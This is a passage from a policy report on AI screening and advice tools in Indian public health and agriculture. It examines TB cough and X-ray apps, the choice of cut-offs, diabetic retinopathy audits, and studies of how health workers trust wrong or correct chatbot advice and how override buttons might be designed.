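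Farmers who want a human expert can ask specialists at government farm science centres through a separate official platform, Kisan Sarathi, according to the Press Information Bureau. It is unclear whether Bharat-VISTAAR can transfer farmers directly to these specialists, which would be an obvious safeguard.

### Errors that advance approval misses

Translation can introduce errors even after experts have approved the content. Several projects in the interview study kept their collections in English, so software had to translate each farmer's question into English and then translate the answer back. Speech recognition can also introduce errors. Farmer.Chat's team found that software could mistake "mushroom" for *masoor*, the red lentil, and a farmer could then receive correct advice about the wrong crop. VetBot, a livestock chatbot, returned treatments for goats when users asked in Tamil about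 lambs, because the two words are nearly the same. Such errors can occur even if every document in the collection is accurate. Shiksha Copilot avoided part of this problem by translating its lesson plans before the final review, but a service that answers live questions cannot do this.

Approved documents can also contradict each other. One expert may recommend a chemical spray and another an organic treatment, and each may be right for a different farm. Digital Green's reviewers agreed on more than 90% of doses and application rates but less often on questions like which treatment to use, so they kept both answers where both were legitimate. Documents can also come to contradict each other as they age. Suppose a 2022 bulletin recommends a pesticide and a 2026 notice bans it. A search by meaning could easily retrieve only the bulletin, because the bulletin more closely matches the farmer's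 question about the pest. Singh and colleagues warn that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years. Someone therefore has to withdraw outdated documents as well as approve new ones.

People also ask about things the collection does not cover. When Rajasthan introduced payments for families with a baby girl, ASHABot, a chatbot for health workers, could not answer questions about them until experts noticed the gap from its logs and added the policy. When the collection has no answer, a tool can tell the user so, answer from the model's general knowledge, as Farmer.Chat now does, or pass the question to a person.

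The last option works only if someone is free to reply. Dennison and colleagues found that patients using CataractBot, an eye hospital's chatbot, would wait for their own doctor, but ASHABot's local experts often replied after the health worker needed the answer. PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Africa, has a help desk for medical and urgent questions. Its software handles about 80% of nearly 12,000 messages a day, leaving roughly 2,400 for the staff.

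## Choosing the cut-off at which a screening tool sends someone for a test

A screening tool produces a new result for every person, so experts cannot approve its results beforehand as they can a lesson plan. Officials can still decide in advance what the cut-off is and what a worker does with the people on either side of it. In most Indian health programmes, a health worker runs the tool, a flagged person gets a laboratory test or a specialist's opinion, and an unflagged person usually goes home.

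This design catches false alarms but not missed cases, as with the follow-up of the pregnancy app's flags in Meena's case. A woman with tuberculosis (TB) whom the tool fails to flag may infect her family before she seeks help. Health workers can still find the design convenient. RL Chungnungi, a CHO in Mizoram, told Wadhwani AI, the developer of the cough app she uses, that when the app doesn't flag someone, "we don't need to proceed with testing those patients." The cut-off therefore largely determines how many sick people go home untested.

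### How TB screening works

Wadhwani AI built that app, Cough Against TB, with the government's Central TB Division. It runs on an ordinary smartphone, even offline. The CHO records a person's cough and enters any symptoms, and the software combines the two into a risk score. Anyone who scores above the cut-off should get a confirmatory test.

Swaasa, a similar app from the Hyderabad company Salcit Technologies, sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a medical van in rural Rajasthan where a pharmacist runs the app and a doctor reviews the report and orders further tests. The doctor could notice a patient who looks ill despite a low score, but a health worker on a village screening round usually has only the app.

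The national programme relies more on chest X-rays. The Central TB Division's *TB Mukt Bharat Abhiyaan* (2026), the plan for a 100-day campaign, provides for more than 2,000 handheld X-ray machines, up from 510 the year before. DeepCXR, an Indian AI tool, reads the images. In 158,000 high-risk villages and urban wards, health teams offer an X-ray to everyone over 14. Elsewhere they focus on people with symptoms and on vulnerable groups, such as people who have diabetes or live with a TB patient. A separate AI tool chose the high-risk places using more than 30 indicators, so a healthy-looking adult's chance of being offered an X-ray depends partly on the score for their village or ward.

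Anyone with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray should then get a molecular test, which looks for the genetic material of the TB bacterium, usually in sputum. A person with symptoms should be tested even if their X-ray is normal.

A radiologist probably does not read most of these X-rays. The campaign plan assigns the reading to DeepCXR, although it also rosters a medical officer and radiographers at each camp and offers video consultations with specialists to patients who need them. The Press Information Bureau says the tool is meant to bypass specialist shortages. The human check is therefore the laboratory test, which only people with an abnormal X-ray result or symptoms receive.

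It is unclear who chose the cut-offs for DeepCXR and Cough Against TB, or whether a district may change them. In *Prospective field deployment of Swaasa® AI for community-based screening of tuberculosis*, Nammi, Sripada and colleagues (2026) explain that users can adjust Swaasa's cut-offs for high sensitivity in screening or for a more even balance of sensitivity and specificity in a clinic. Their own pilot used fixed cut-offs within a proprietary algorithm. A health department that buys such a tool should at least know the cut-off and the reason for it, because the cut-off also determines its laboratories' workload.

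### How accurate the TB tools are

The public evidence on cough apps is modest. Narayana Rao Sripada, Salcit's founder, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that Swaasa has a sensitivity of about 80% for TB and a specificity of about 65%. Rakesh Kumar, an epidemiologist at the government-run All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS), put the sensitivity at 75–80% in a study of more than 6,000 patients. An AIIMS professor suggested the idea behind the tool, so the institute is not fully independent of it.

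If a tool separates sick and healthy people poorly, no cut-off can make up for it. Researchers can summarise a tool's accuracy across all cut-offs as the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Stop TB Partnership's *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring* reports scores between 0.69 and 0.74 for the algorithms in the CODA TB DREAM Challenge, an open competition that used cough recordings from India and six other countries. The same review lists scores of 0.94 and 0.95 from developers who tested on their own data.

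In December 2025, health workers were already using Cough Against TB in 91 districts while ICMR was still validating it, according to *From cough sounds to X-Rays* (2025), a news summary by Vision IAS, a coaching company for civil-service candidates.

The minister Anupriya Patel told Parliament that ICMR had validated and recommended DeepCXR, according to The Week's *AI-driven tools used for TB screening under 100-day intensified campaign* (2025). Outsiders have had little chance to check the validation. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray (DeepCXR) for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* compared the tool with a radiologist's reading, but took its accuracy figures from unpublished ICMR data. It also assumed that 15% of the people screened had TB. In a village camp the figure is likely to be well under 1%, so a much higher proportion of the flags will be false alarms.

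A government health technology assessment in 2025 compared several X-ray tools with manual reading. Scoop's *When AI Serves The Underserved By Bridging Access Gaps*, an article in favour of the technology, reports that the tools' pooled accuracy met the World Health Organization's criteria and was no worse than manual reading. Pooled accuracy can be good even if one of the tools is weak, so this result doesn't show how good DeepCXR is.

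X-ray software also tends to do less well in people without symptoms, whom mass screening is supposed to reach. Scott et al. (2025) found that its accuracy in separating TB from healthy lungs was 0.79 in people without symptoms and 0.85 in people with them, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. In the same study, a cut-off of 5 caught 90% of cases with a specificity of 44.9%. Raising the cut-off to 10 lowered sensitivity to 85% and raised specificity only to 54.1%.

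These weaknesses do not make symptom checks a good substitute. Without chest X-rays, India's 2019–2021 national TB survey would have missed nearly 43% of cases, according to Science Chronicle (2025). In the national campaign's first 13 months, about 35% of the 2.7 million people newly diagnosed had no symptoms.

### What happened to the people who were flagged

The best public record of follow-up comes from Delhi. Between July 2025 and March 2026, health teams there took chest X-rays of 168,568 people aged 15 and over in urban slums, and software from the Mumbai company Qure.ai read the images. The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports the results, which researchers from the health department and its partner organisation published in August. The software flagged 18,377 people, or 10.9%. Of these, 16,866 completed a molecular test and 877 had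 TB.

In Delhi, 91.7% of flagged people completed the test. The researchers credit this high rate to staff collecting sputum at the screening site and sending it to the laboratory through an existing transport network. Patients screened in the Rajasthan van had to go to the district hospital for a sputum test and a scan, and some very probably never went. Even in Delhi, 1,511 flagged people did not complete the test. If TB was as common among them as among those who did, about 79 of them had the disease.

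About 19 people took the test for every case it confirmed. That is a reasonable yield for screening, but the study can't show how many cases the software missed, because the programme offered the test only to people with flagged X-rays, not to the other 150,000.

The Swaasa pilot in East Godavari district, Andhra Pradesh, has the same gap. Over about six weeks from February 2026, ASHAs and ANMs went from house to house with company staff and screened 7,879 people. The app rated 780 of them at medium or high risk, of whom 11 had TB, about one in 71. Nammi and colleagues, who include Salcit's founder, acknowledge the burden of false alarms and make no claim about sensitivity.

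At the 65% specificity Salcit gives for TB, the app should have flagged about 2,750 healthy people in this group, but it flagged fewer than 800 people in all. The villagers may have had healthier lungs than the clinic patients in earlier studies. The company may also have used a stricter cut-off, in which case the app probably caught fewer than 80% of the cases. Nobody can tell which without testing some of the people the app did not flag.

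The number of people who completed the test is also hard to verify. Nammi and colleagues report that all 780 did, but their monthly figures don't match. In March, one health centre recorded 280 flagged people and 429 tests. Some of those tests may have been repeats or tests of people the app had not flagged.

The company presented the results more favourably in the press. Deccan Chronicle's *Smartphone-based Cough Diagnosis Helps Detect Potential TB Cases in AP* reported that the pilot raised diagnostic yield by around 15% over conventional methods. In the published study, 1.41% of flagged people had TB, compared with 1.34% of those referred in earlier screening, a relative improvement of 5%. The 780 tests found 11 cases, and would have found 10 or 11 at the earlier rate.

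### The reported 13% rise in TB diagnoses

A similar claim about Cough Against TB has spread more widely. Vision IAS credits the app with a 13% increase in TB diagnoses compared with traditional methods. The closest official source is a written reply to Parliament of 5 December 2025, in which the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare reported an "additional yield of 12-16%" in the areas that use the app. The ministry was responding to a question about whether anyone had assessed the efficiency of such tools, but it gave no number of cases, comparison group or named study.

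Wadhwani AI's website once described the same range as an increase in TB diagnoses. The later version, *Using the Sound of a Cough to Fight a Global Epidemic*, reports only that 289,777 people were screened and 37,802 were flagged. The flagged share is also 13%, but it doesn't measure an increase in diagnoses. Neither count shows how many flagged people took a confirmatory test or how many had TB.

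The increase could be real but have little to do with the software. In Mizoram, CHOs began using the app at health camps that non-profits had helped set up. More camps would find more TB with any screening method. Testing any extra group of people would also find some more cases, so a fair comparison has to involve a similar number of tests.

A better study would ask the same people about symptoms and record their coughs, then test everyone either method selects. The researchers could count the cases that only the app caught and the extra tests needed to find them. If they also tested a random sample of the rest, they could estimate how many cases both methods missed. Until someone publishes such a study, the 13% figure is an unsupported official claim, and a state should not use it to plan.

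Cough Against TB may still help, regardless of its accuracy, by persuading people to get tested. Mimi Klalroliani, another CHO in Mizoram, said people are more willing to take a test when the app flags them than when she only lists their symptoms. This trust is a risk when the app misses a case, because someone with a bad cough and a reassuring result may be harder to persuade to take a test.

### Which cut-off should a district choose?

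Suppose a district screens 10,000 people and 50 of them have TB. Screening in the Delhi slums found a similar rate, with tests confirming 52 cases for every 10,000 people screened. The table compares two invented settings of a tool, then shows the results with an added rule that workers refer anyone with symptoms, whatever the tool's result.

| Setting | Cases found | Cases missed | People sent for a test | Tests per case found |
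|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: 90% sensitivity, 75% specificity | 45 | 5 | about 2,530 | 56 |
| Stricter: 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 40 | 10 | about 1,035 | 26 |
| Stricter, plus anyone with symptoms | 45 | 5 | about 1,490 | 33 |

The looser setting finds five more people with TB than the stricter one but requires about 1,500 more tests, or 300 for each extra case. If the laboratory can handle the extra tests, they are probably worth doing. A healthy person who is wrongly flagged has to give a sputum sample and may worry for some days, whereas someone whose TB is missed can be ill and infectious for months. The campaign plan generally schedules a new X-ray only after 12 months.

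Many districts could not do the extra tests quickly. In the campaign's first 13 months, laboratories ran 15.6 million molecular tests on about 9,300 machines, or a little over four per machine per day. The machines may be able to do more, but at that rate a district with five of them would need almost four months for 2,530 tests and about seven weeks for 1,035.

When there are too few tests for everyone flagged, the stricter setting finds more cases. With that setting, a district with 1,035 tests could follow up everyone it flags among 10,000 people and find 40 cases. With the looser setting, the tests would run out after about 4,100 people, and the district would find 18. Delays also make people give up on getting tested. If only two-thirds of flagged people completed a test under the looser setting, the district would confirm 30 cases. With the stricter setting and Delhi's completion rate,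 it would confirm about 37.

Scott et al. found a similar trade-off when they compared X-ray software with a molecular test for everyone. Using the software to choose whom to test cut the cost per case found and treated by 20–53%, but it found 40–59% of cases, compared with 65% when everyone was tested.

A district with limited test capacity should therefore choose the stricter cut-off and tell workers to refer anyone with symptoms, whatever the tool's result. If half of the ten missed cases have symptoms, and so do 5% of the healthy people the tool did not flag, this combination finds as many cases as the looser cut-off with about 1,000 fewer tests (last row of the table).

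The symptom rule would require more tests than the looser cut-off if more than about one in six healthy people reported symptoms. The campaign's list has ten symptoms, including fatigue and loss of appetite, which are common in people without TB. A district whose laboratory falls behind could first test people with a long-lasting cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss, the four symptoms that health workers in Mizoram checked before they had the app.

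The rule may also help less with cough apps, because their scores already include symptoms, so most of the TB cases they miss could be in people without symptoms. The Andhra Pradesh pilot suggests that symptoms still matter. Seven of the 23 flagged people with symptoms had TB, compared with four of the 757 without. But these figures cover only flagged people, so they don't show how common TB is among people with symptoms and a low score.

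A standing rule also means the worker doesn't have to decide for herself to overrule the tool, which a junior worker may be reluctant to do. The national plan already requires a test for anyone with symptoms, but Chungnungi's account suggests that, at least in 2024, some workers treated a low score on the cough app as final. The app should therefore show this requirement on its result screen, next to the words "low risk".

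A district could use different cut-offs for different groups. Suppose 2 in 100 people who live with a TB patient have the disease themselves. At the looser setting, finding one case in this group would then take about 15 tests instead of 56. The district could use that setting for these households and the stricter one for everyone else.

### Eye screening: specialists check a sample afterwards

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes, works in much the same way. A technician photographs the back of the eye, software grades the damage, and patients above a certain grade go to an ophthalmologist. At one large Indian provider, specialists have also re-read photographs that the software graded as healthy.

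Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, studied ARDA, a Google system that Aravind Eye Hospitals has used on more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. About once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, the researchers drew a random sample of photographs, regardless of the software's grade. Three ophthalmologists graded each one. The final sample had 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites.

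For the two most serious stages of the disease, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four serious cases too low, but still as moderate, and Aravind refers everyone graded moderate or above. Because this referral cut-off is well below the serious stages, all 146 patients with serious disease still got a referral. With 146 cases, the true share of serious cases missed for referral could still be as high as about 2%.

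The software did less well when the researchers also counted swelling at the centre of the retina, which also threatens sight. It failed to refer 3.7% of these patients, or roughly 15 of 398. Aravind also had to refer many patients because their photographs were poor. The software rejected 20.9% of photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists.

The study probably makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because it left out photographs on which the three graders could not agree, and these are likely to be the hardest ones. Several of the researchers also work for Google. Even so, the evidence on India's TB tools includes no comparable public check. Such a check matters most at Aravind's diabetes clinics, where patients got a photograph and a grade from the software but no full eye examination. At the vision centres, ophthalmologists reviewed cases remotely,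 and at the hospitals they examined patients in person.

Other eye tools have done much worse in Indian conditions, so Aravind's results don't apply to them. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested software that its developers had built on hospital photographs of dilated eyes. Field workers in 20 regions of India photographed the eyes of 11,199 patients with handheld cameras, without dilating their pupils. The software caught only 62.7% of the eyes that needed a referral, and 70% of its referrals were false alarms.

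*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several systems for possible use in India's public health service. Their sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and their specificity from 14.3% to 96.0%. A system with a specificity of 14.3% would refer six out of seven healthy people. The researchers preferred one with a specificity of 96.0%, although its sensitivity of 68.3% meant it missed nearly a third of cases. That system may suit a place with very few ophthalmologists, but it is a poor choice if unflagged patients get no other examination.

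MadhuNetrAI, the government's own eye-screening tool, is still small by comparison. By early 2026 it had helped screen more than 10,000 patients at 40 facilities in 11 states, according to BioVoice News' *Wadhwani AI and AIIMS’ MadhuNetrAI wins top recognition* (2026). Wadhwani AI's *Saving Sight Through AI* puts the number at 13,862 and cites an AIIMS evaluation that found 96% sensitivity and 97% specificity. That evaluation was not independent, because an AIIMS eye centre developed the tool.

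The armed forces' medical service began a MadhuNetrAI programme in December 2025, in which medical officers, nurses and healthcare assistants run the tool, according to IANS's *India launches AI-driven community screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The first phase covers seven places. Patients whose sight is in danger go to retina specialists at designated district hospitals, according to Construction World's *AFMS Launches AI-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. It is unclear whether anyone re-reads a sample of the photographs that MadhuNetrAI grades as healthy. This would take little work at the current scale, since three specialists grading 400 photographs a quarter, as at Aravind, would cover a sizeable share of all the patients so far.

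### Newborns, oral cancer and the Andhra Pradesh pilots

The confirmatory step can be very simple. ASHAs in some areas use Shishu Maapan, a phone app that estimates a newborn's size from a short video, according to a CNA report on AI among frontline workers. A low estimate could lead to extra home visits or a referral. A scale can confirm the baby's weight in a minute, and it works equally well for babies the app rates as normal. An ASHA with a working scale should weigh any baby who looks small or feeds badly, whatever the app's estimate.

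Oral cancer is at the other extreme, because a suspicious patch in the mouth needs a specialist's examination and usually a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a piece of tissue for laboratory testing. The official account of the AI tools in nine states, as carried by webindia123, covers their deployment but not their accuracy or who confirms a flag. A state that adopts one of these tools should work out how many biopsies its hospitals can do before it sets the cut-off.

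In March 2026, Andhra Pradesh had 18 developers testing about 40 devices in 18 government hospitals and health centres, according to South First's *Andhra Pradesh pilots AI tools to screen TB, anaemia, cataract* (2026). The Swaasa study was one of these pilots. Officials plan to assess accuracy before deciding on wider use, which is a better order than Cough Against TB followed.

Staff at a hospital in Guntur screen for cataract by photographing the eye with a smartphone. A tool flags some patients for further evaluation or surgery, so an eye doctor will see them before any operation. A hospital in Paderu is testing a tool that estimates haemoglobin from a picture of the eye region, so that health workers can screen people for anaemia without drawing blood. The test to confirm its result is the blood test it would otherwise replace. National TB camps already measure haemoglobin for everyone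 who attends, so the state could try the tool there and compare every result, including the normal ones, with the measured value.

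## Whether frontline workers disagree with the machine when they should

Many errors fall outside a standing rule such as "refer anyone with symptoms". The worker then has to notice that the output is wrong and be willing to act against it. Researchers have studied how well ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan notice errors. There is less evidence on whether they would act, and most of it comes from interviews.

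### Confidence and performance

Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 ASHAs in western Uttar Pradesh by phone in mid-2020 for *It cannot do all of my work*. Each had first watched a short video in which a health worker points her phone at a sick baby and a fictional app diagnoses pneumonia. The video mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes. Seventeen of the women said they would trust it, and six said they would believe it over their own diagnosis. Yet 15 were sure they would know when the app was wrong, and only one considered that she might miss an error.

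These answers measure stated trust in an imagined tool, and they date from before health workers had chatbots built on large language models. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, came closer to measuring behaviour. In August 2024 they showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of a WhatsApp chat in which a chatbot answers an ASHA's question. None of the women had used such a chatbot. About half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Each woman saw four answers and decided whether she would follow the advice.

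The ASHAs accepted 58.7% of the wrong answers to routine questions, such as when a baby should get the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. They accepted 61.7% of the wrong answers to harder questions, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth. Overall, they accepted 74 of 123 wrong answers and 103 of 121 correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The women made real decisions, but in an exercise with no patient and no working chatbot.

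One participant's account shows why a wrong answer can be hard to catch. The chatbot told her that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but the chatbot added that another ASHA from her health centre had given the same advice, so she supposed it was a new rule that her training had not covered.

Workers also differ in what they know, so one may miss an error that is obvious to another. In a study by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (September 2026), an actor posing as a woman seeking family-planning advice phoned 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan. The ASHAs' estimates of the recovery time after sterilisation ranged from eight days to two months, and none of them said she was unsure of her figure. A chatbot that gave a wrong figure within that range would have seemed right to some of them.

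Even a worker who knows the right answer may not use it. One ASHA told the caller twice that getting pregnant again with a nine-month-old at home would do no harm, yet in an interview straight afterwards she correctly described the risks of a short gap between births. Sehgal and colleagues were studying how ASHAs counsel women, not their trust in AI, but the case is a reason to doubt the 15 women who expected to recognise an app's mistakes.

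### Whose voice the chatbot uses

Wadhwa and colleagues mainly tested whether the way the chatbot presented its advice affected the ASHAs' decisions. They wrote each answer in four versions with the same advice: one was neutral, one cited the share of ASHAs in the area who followed the practice, one told a story about a fellow ASHA, and one cited health department guidelines. The table converts their percentages into counts and combines the routine and harder questions.

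| Voice | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Health department | 2 of 25 (8%) | 4 of 39 (10%) |
| Neutral | 18 of 33 (55%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Share of local ASHAs | 20 of 29 (69%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |
| Fellow ASHA's story | 34 of 36 (94%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |

The ASHAs liked the fellow ASHA's voice best. It won 53 of its 61 comparisons with another version, while the health department's voice won only 11. The ASHAs also almost always followed the fellow ASHA's advice when it was wrong, yet a programme that let workers pick their favourite would have chosen that version.

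Wadhwa and colleagues think the formal tone made the women stop and compare the advice with their training, and some of the women described doing this. But the tone may have mattered less than whether an answer referred to a rule the women knew. One of the wrong official answers claimed that, under the department's guidelines, an ASHA should stop insisting on a hospital birth once the family refuses. An ASHA who has learned the guidelines can recognise that as false. She cannot check a story about a colleague who stopped insisting, and the story may well be true.

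The difference between 8% and 94% is too large to be due to chance, although the 8% comes from only 25 answers. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that an official voice could become routine and lose its effect, so the 8% might rise with use. For now, a state chatbot should name the guideline behind its advice and not invent friendly colleagues.

### Explanations shown with a diagnosis

Some developers hope that workers will catch more errors if the software shows how it reached a result. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues explored this with 35 ASHAs in western Uttar Pradesh. Each woman used a tablet to photograph a baby doll coloured yellow. A mock app then reported moderate or severe jaundice, a result the researchers had set in advance without using AI. The app also showed two pictures marking the parts of the doll's body that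 had supposedly influenced the result. The pictures were simplified versions of those produced by LIME and SHAP, two common methods for explaining a model's predictions.

All 35 women struggled with the pictures. Most thought the marked areas were the parts of the body that had jaundice, and only one could use the colour scale. The researchers redesigned the pictures several times. Removing the colours helped a few women, but most still misread the pictures.

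The women misunderstood the explanations but trusted the app more because of them. When a picture conflicted with what a woman knew about jaundice, she tended to doubt herself rather than the app. "A machine can never be wrong," one of them said. They still wanted explanations, partly to learn from them and partly to convince parents.

The study observed how ASHAs read the screens, but it did not test whether they would reject a wrong diagnosis. It also used a type of explanation designed for older image-recognition software. A current chatbot can give explanations in ordinary Hindi, which would be easier to understand but not necessarily easier to check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) warns that an explanation produced after a prediction may not reflect how the model reached it. A persuasive explanation of this kind could increase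 trust without helping the doctor spot errors.

An "explorable" explanation lets the worker change an input and see whether the result changes. Meena's ASHA could raise the blood pressure reading in the pregnancy app until the label switched from "routine follow-up" to "high risk". She could also learn what the app ignores. If it has no field for a puffy face, Meena's puffy face cannot affect the score. This exercise would suit a training session better than a home visit. Understanding the app better is useful, but a study would have to find that workers reject more wrong outputs afterwards to show that the exercise protects patients.

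### Automation bias among specialists

People with far more training than an ASHA also follow wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

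These figures transfer only loosely to frontline workers in India. The researchers made up the suggestions, made them wrong far more often than a working system's would be, and put no patient at risk. An ASHA's task also differs from a radiologist's. She usually has to decide only whether to refer a patient, whom she can talk to and examine, but she has much less medical knowledge to help her question the machine's suggestions. The effect on her could therefore be larger or smaller than on a radiologist, though the experiment makes it unlikely that experience alone would protect her.

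A smaller study in the same review concerns missed cases, the main danger in Indian screening. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and its researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the readers seem to have treated the lack of a flag as reassurance, much as some health workers in Mizoram did with the cough app.

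Warning people about AI errors may not be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. ASHAs, whose induction is short, are unlikely to get 20 hours of training on AI.

An AI tool that is usually right can improve results overall even if its users follow some of its mistakes. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard reading by two radiologists.

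### Rejecting correct advice

Workers can also reject correct answers. The ASHAs in Rajasthan rejected 18 of the 121 correct answers, about 15%. Wadhwa and colleagues consider this less serious than accepting wrong ones, because a worker who ignores good advice falls back on her training, supervisor and colleagues. That is reasonable for a question about a vaccination date, but less reassuring when the correct output is a warning. If a worker dismisses a true warning of pneumonia, the baby is no worse off than without the app, but may still go untreated.

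Rejections of correct answers could also be more common in practice, because a good chatbot is right much more often than the one in the experiment. If a chatbot gave 1,000 answers and 50 were wrong, ASHAs would follow about 30 of the wrong answers and reject about 140 of the correct ones at the rates in the experiment. The real numbers will differ, but a programme that counts only the wrong answers that workers follow could miss many correct answers that they reject.

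Many of the ASHAs Okolo and colleagues interviewed planned to rerun the test if they doubted the app's diagnosis. Repeating it once is sensible, since the first photograph may have been blurred. But some intended to continue until the result matched their own judgement, in which case the app could never reveal a worker's mistake. It would be safer to repeat the test once and refer the patient if the result still differs from the worker's judgement.

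Doctors may reject good advice too. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation.

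Some workers miss correct advice because they don't open the tool. Nineteen of the 20 ASHAs in the September 2026 study had heard of ASHA Saheli, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers their clinical questions, but none had used it in the past month. One blamed her workload and another the cost of using WhatsApp. With such pressures, an extra step on the screen could put workers off the tool altogether.

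### What disagreement can cost a worker

A worker who spots an error may have good reasons to keep quiet. One ASHA told Wadhwa and colleagues that she had once typed 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100 and asked her supervisor how to correct it. He scolded her in front of 15 other ASHAs and told her to leave the job if she could not do such a simple thing. "After that I stopped asking about my mistakes," she said. She would probably be just as reluctant to tell him that the official app had made a mistake. *ASHABot* (2024) reports that ASHAs also take questions to ASHABot that they hesitate to ask their supervisors.

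ASHAs also have reason to see official technology as a way of monitoring them. Pattanaik and Dutta (2025), in *mHealth and pandemic communication in the Global South*, found that ASHAs came under coercive pressure during the COVID-19 pandemic to buy smartphones to document their work. New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front Line Women* describes an ASHA in Maharashtra who spends her evenings filling in compulsory government apps and reporting to supervisors in several WhatsApp groups. Several women in Sehgal and colleagues' study seemed to think the researchers were assessing them for the government.

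In the experiment with the four voices, the ASHAs rejected nearly all the wrong advice attributed to the health department, but they did so in a private session with a researcher. Nobody tested whether they would do the same if the app recorded each refusal under their name and a supervisor could read it.

Disagreeing with the app can also make a family trust the worker less. Three of the 21 ASHAs in the 2020 interviews said they would not tell patients if the app malfunctioned or contradicted them. One planned to say she suddenly felt ill and would come back later. Nineteen of the 21 thought patients would believe them over the app, but some also hoped the app would make their diagnoses more convincing. If the app has shown a family that their baby is healthy, the ASHA has to persuade them to travel to a clinic on her word alone. If the doctor then finds nothing wrong, the family may be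 harder to persuade next time.

A frontline worker's task-based pay and the national health AI strategy do little to offset the drawbacks of disagreeing with the app. Supervisors could make disagreement easier by treating some unnecessary referrals as normal, as they already have to do with the app's false alarms.

### Designing the override

Screen design can make it easier or harder for workers to disagree with the tool. None of the studies of ASHAs above compared override designs, so the evidence for the four options below is indirect.

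One option is to ask for the worker's judgement first. The pregnancy app would ask Meena's ASHA whether Meena should see the ANM today, and only then show the risk score. Sánchez favours forming a view before consulting the AI, but presents this as a proposal, not a tested method. The closest evidence is earlier research, cited by Wadhwa and colleagues, which found that prompts such as "are you sure?" reduced over-reliance.

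Asking the worker whether she is concerned before showing her the app's score could help even if she never changes her mind, because the programme could send the auxiliary nurse midwife (ANM) whenever either the worker or the app is concerned. But this adds a step to every case, and a busy worker might tap "no" each time just to reach the score.

The evidence from ASHAs mostly counts against using percentages to show uncertainty. When the jaundice app displayed "95% confidence", one woman thought it was a body temperature in Fahrenheit, and was then puzzled by the 3% and 2% next to the other possible results. The researchers also tried making the picture of the most likely result the largest, but several women thought the pictures showed children of different ages.

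The Hindi word for "predicted" can also mean "prophecy", and this ambiguity accidentally led one ASHA to conclude that the app's result was uncertain and that a doctor would make the actual diagnosis. Okolo and colleagues had wanted workers to see the output as a prediction, not a firm diagnosis. A plain instruction such as "The app is not sure. Measure again" may therefore work better than a number, though nobody in these studies tested one. It would not help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result.

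A third option is to require a reason for each override. Sánchez supports recording why a doctor accepted or rejected a recommendation, but bases this on an opinion article, not an experiment. Among the ASHAs interviewed in 2020, ten were willing to enter a correction in the app and five were not, one of whom said it would add to her work. If accepting a result takes one tap and rejecting it takes a written paragraph, the design encourages workers to accept results. The app could instead let the worker act immediately and choose a reason from a short list later.

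The simplest option is a "refer anyway" button that works whatever the score. It would suit ASHAs, who already refer patients on their own judgement. Ten of the women interviewed in 2020 said that if a child were seriously ill, they would go to the hospital and not waste time on a faulty app. Their answers support the idea but do not show that workers would use the button or choose the right patients.

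The button would add work for those who receive the referrals. In the earlier example of 100 pregnant women, the app flagged 29 and missed three of the 15 with complications. Suppose ASHAs pressed the button for seven of the 71 unflagged women, and one of the seven had a complication. The ANM would make 36 visits instead of 29 and find 13 cases instead of 12. Seven extra visits are worth making to find one more case, but if workers pressed the button for everyone, the ANM would have to visit all 100 women.

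A "refer anyway" button is probably the best starting point for ASHAs, because it takes almost no time to use and a mistake leads to an extra check rather than a missed one. The referral slip should look the same whether the worker or the app raised the concern, so that the family does not see a disagreement. Cancelling a flag is riskier and should be harder. An ASHA who thinks a flag is wrong could record her doubt, but the ANM should still examine the patient before anyone clears the flag.

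## Passing a chatbot's unanswered questions to supervisors and doctors

An ASHA who doubts an app's result can refer the patient on her own judgement. But when the software cannot answer her question, she depends on someone else to reply, as Meena's ASHA did when she asked about the tablets.

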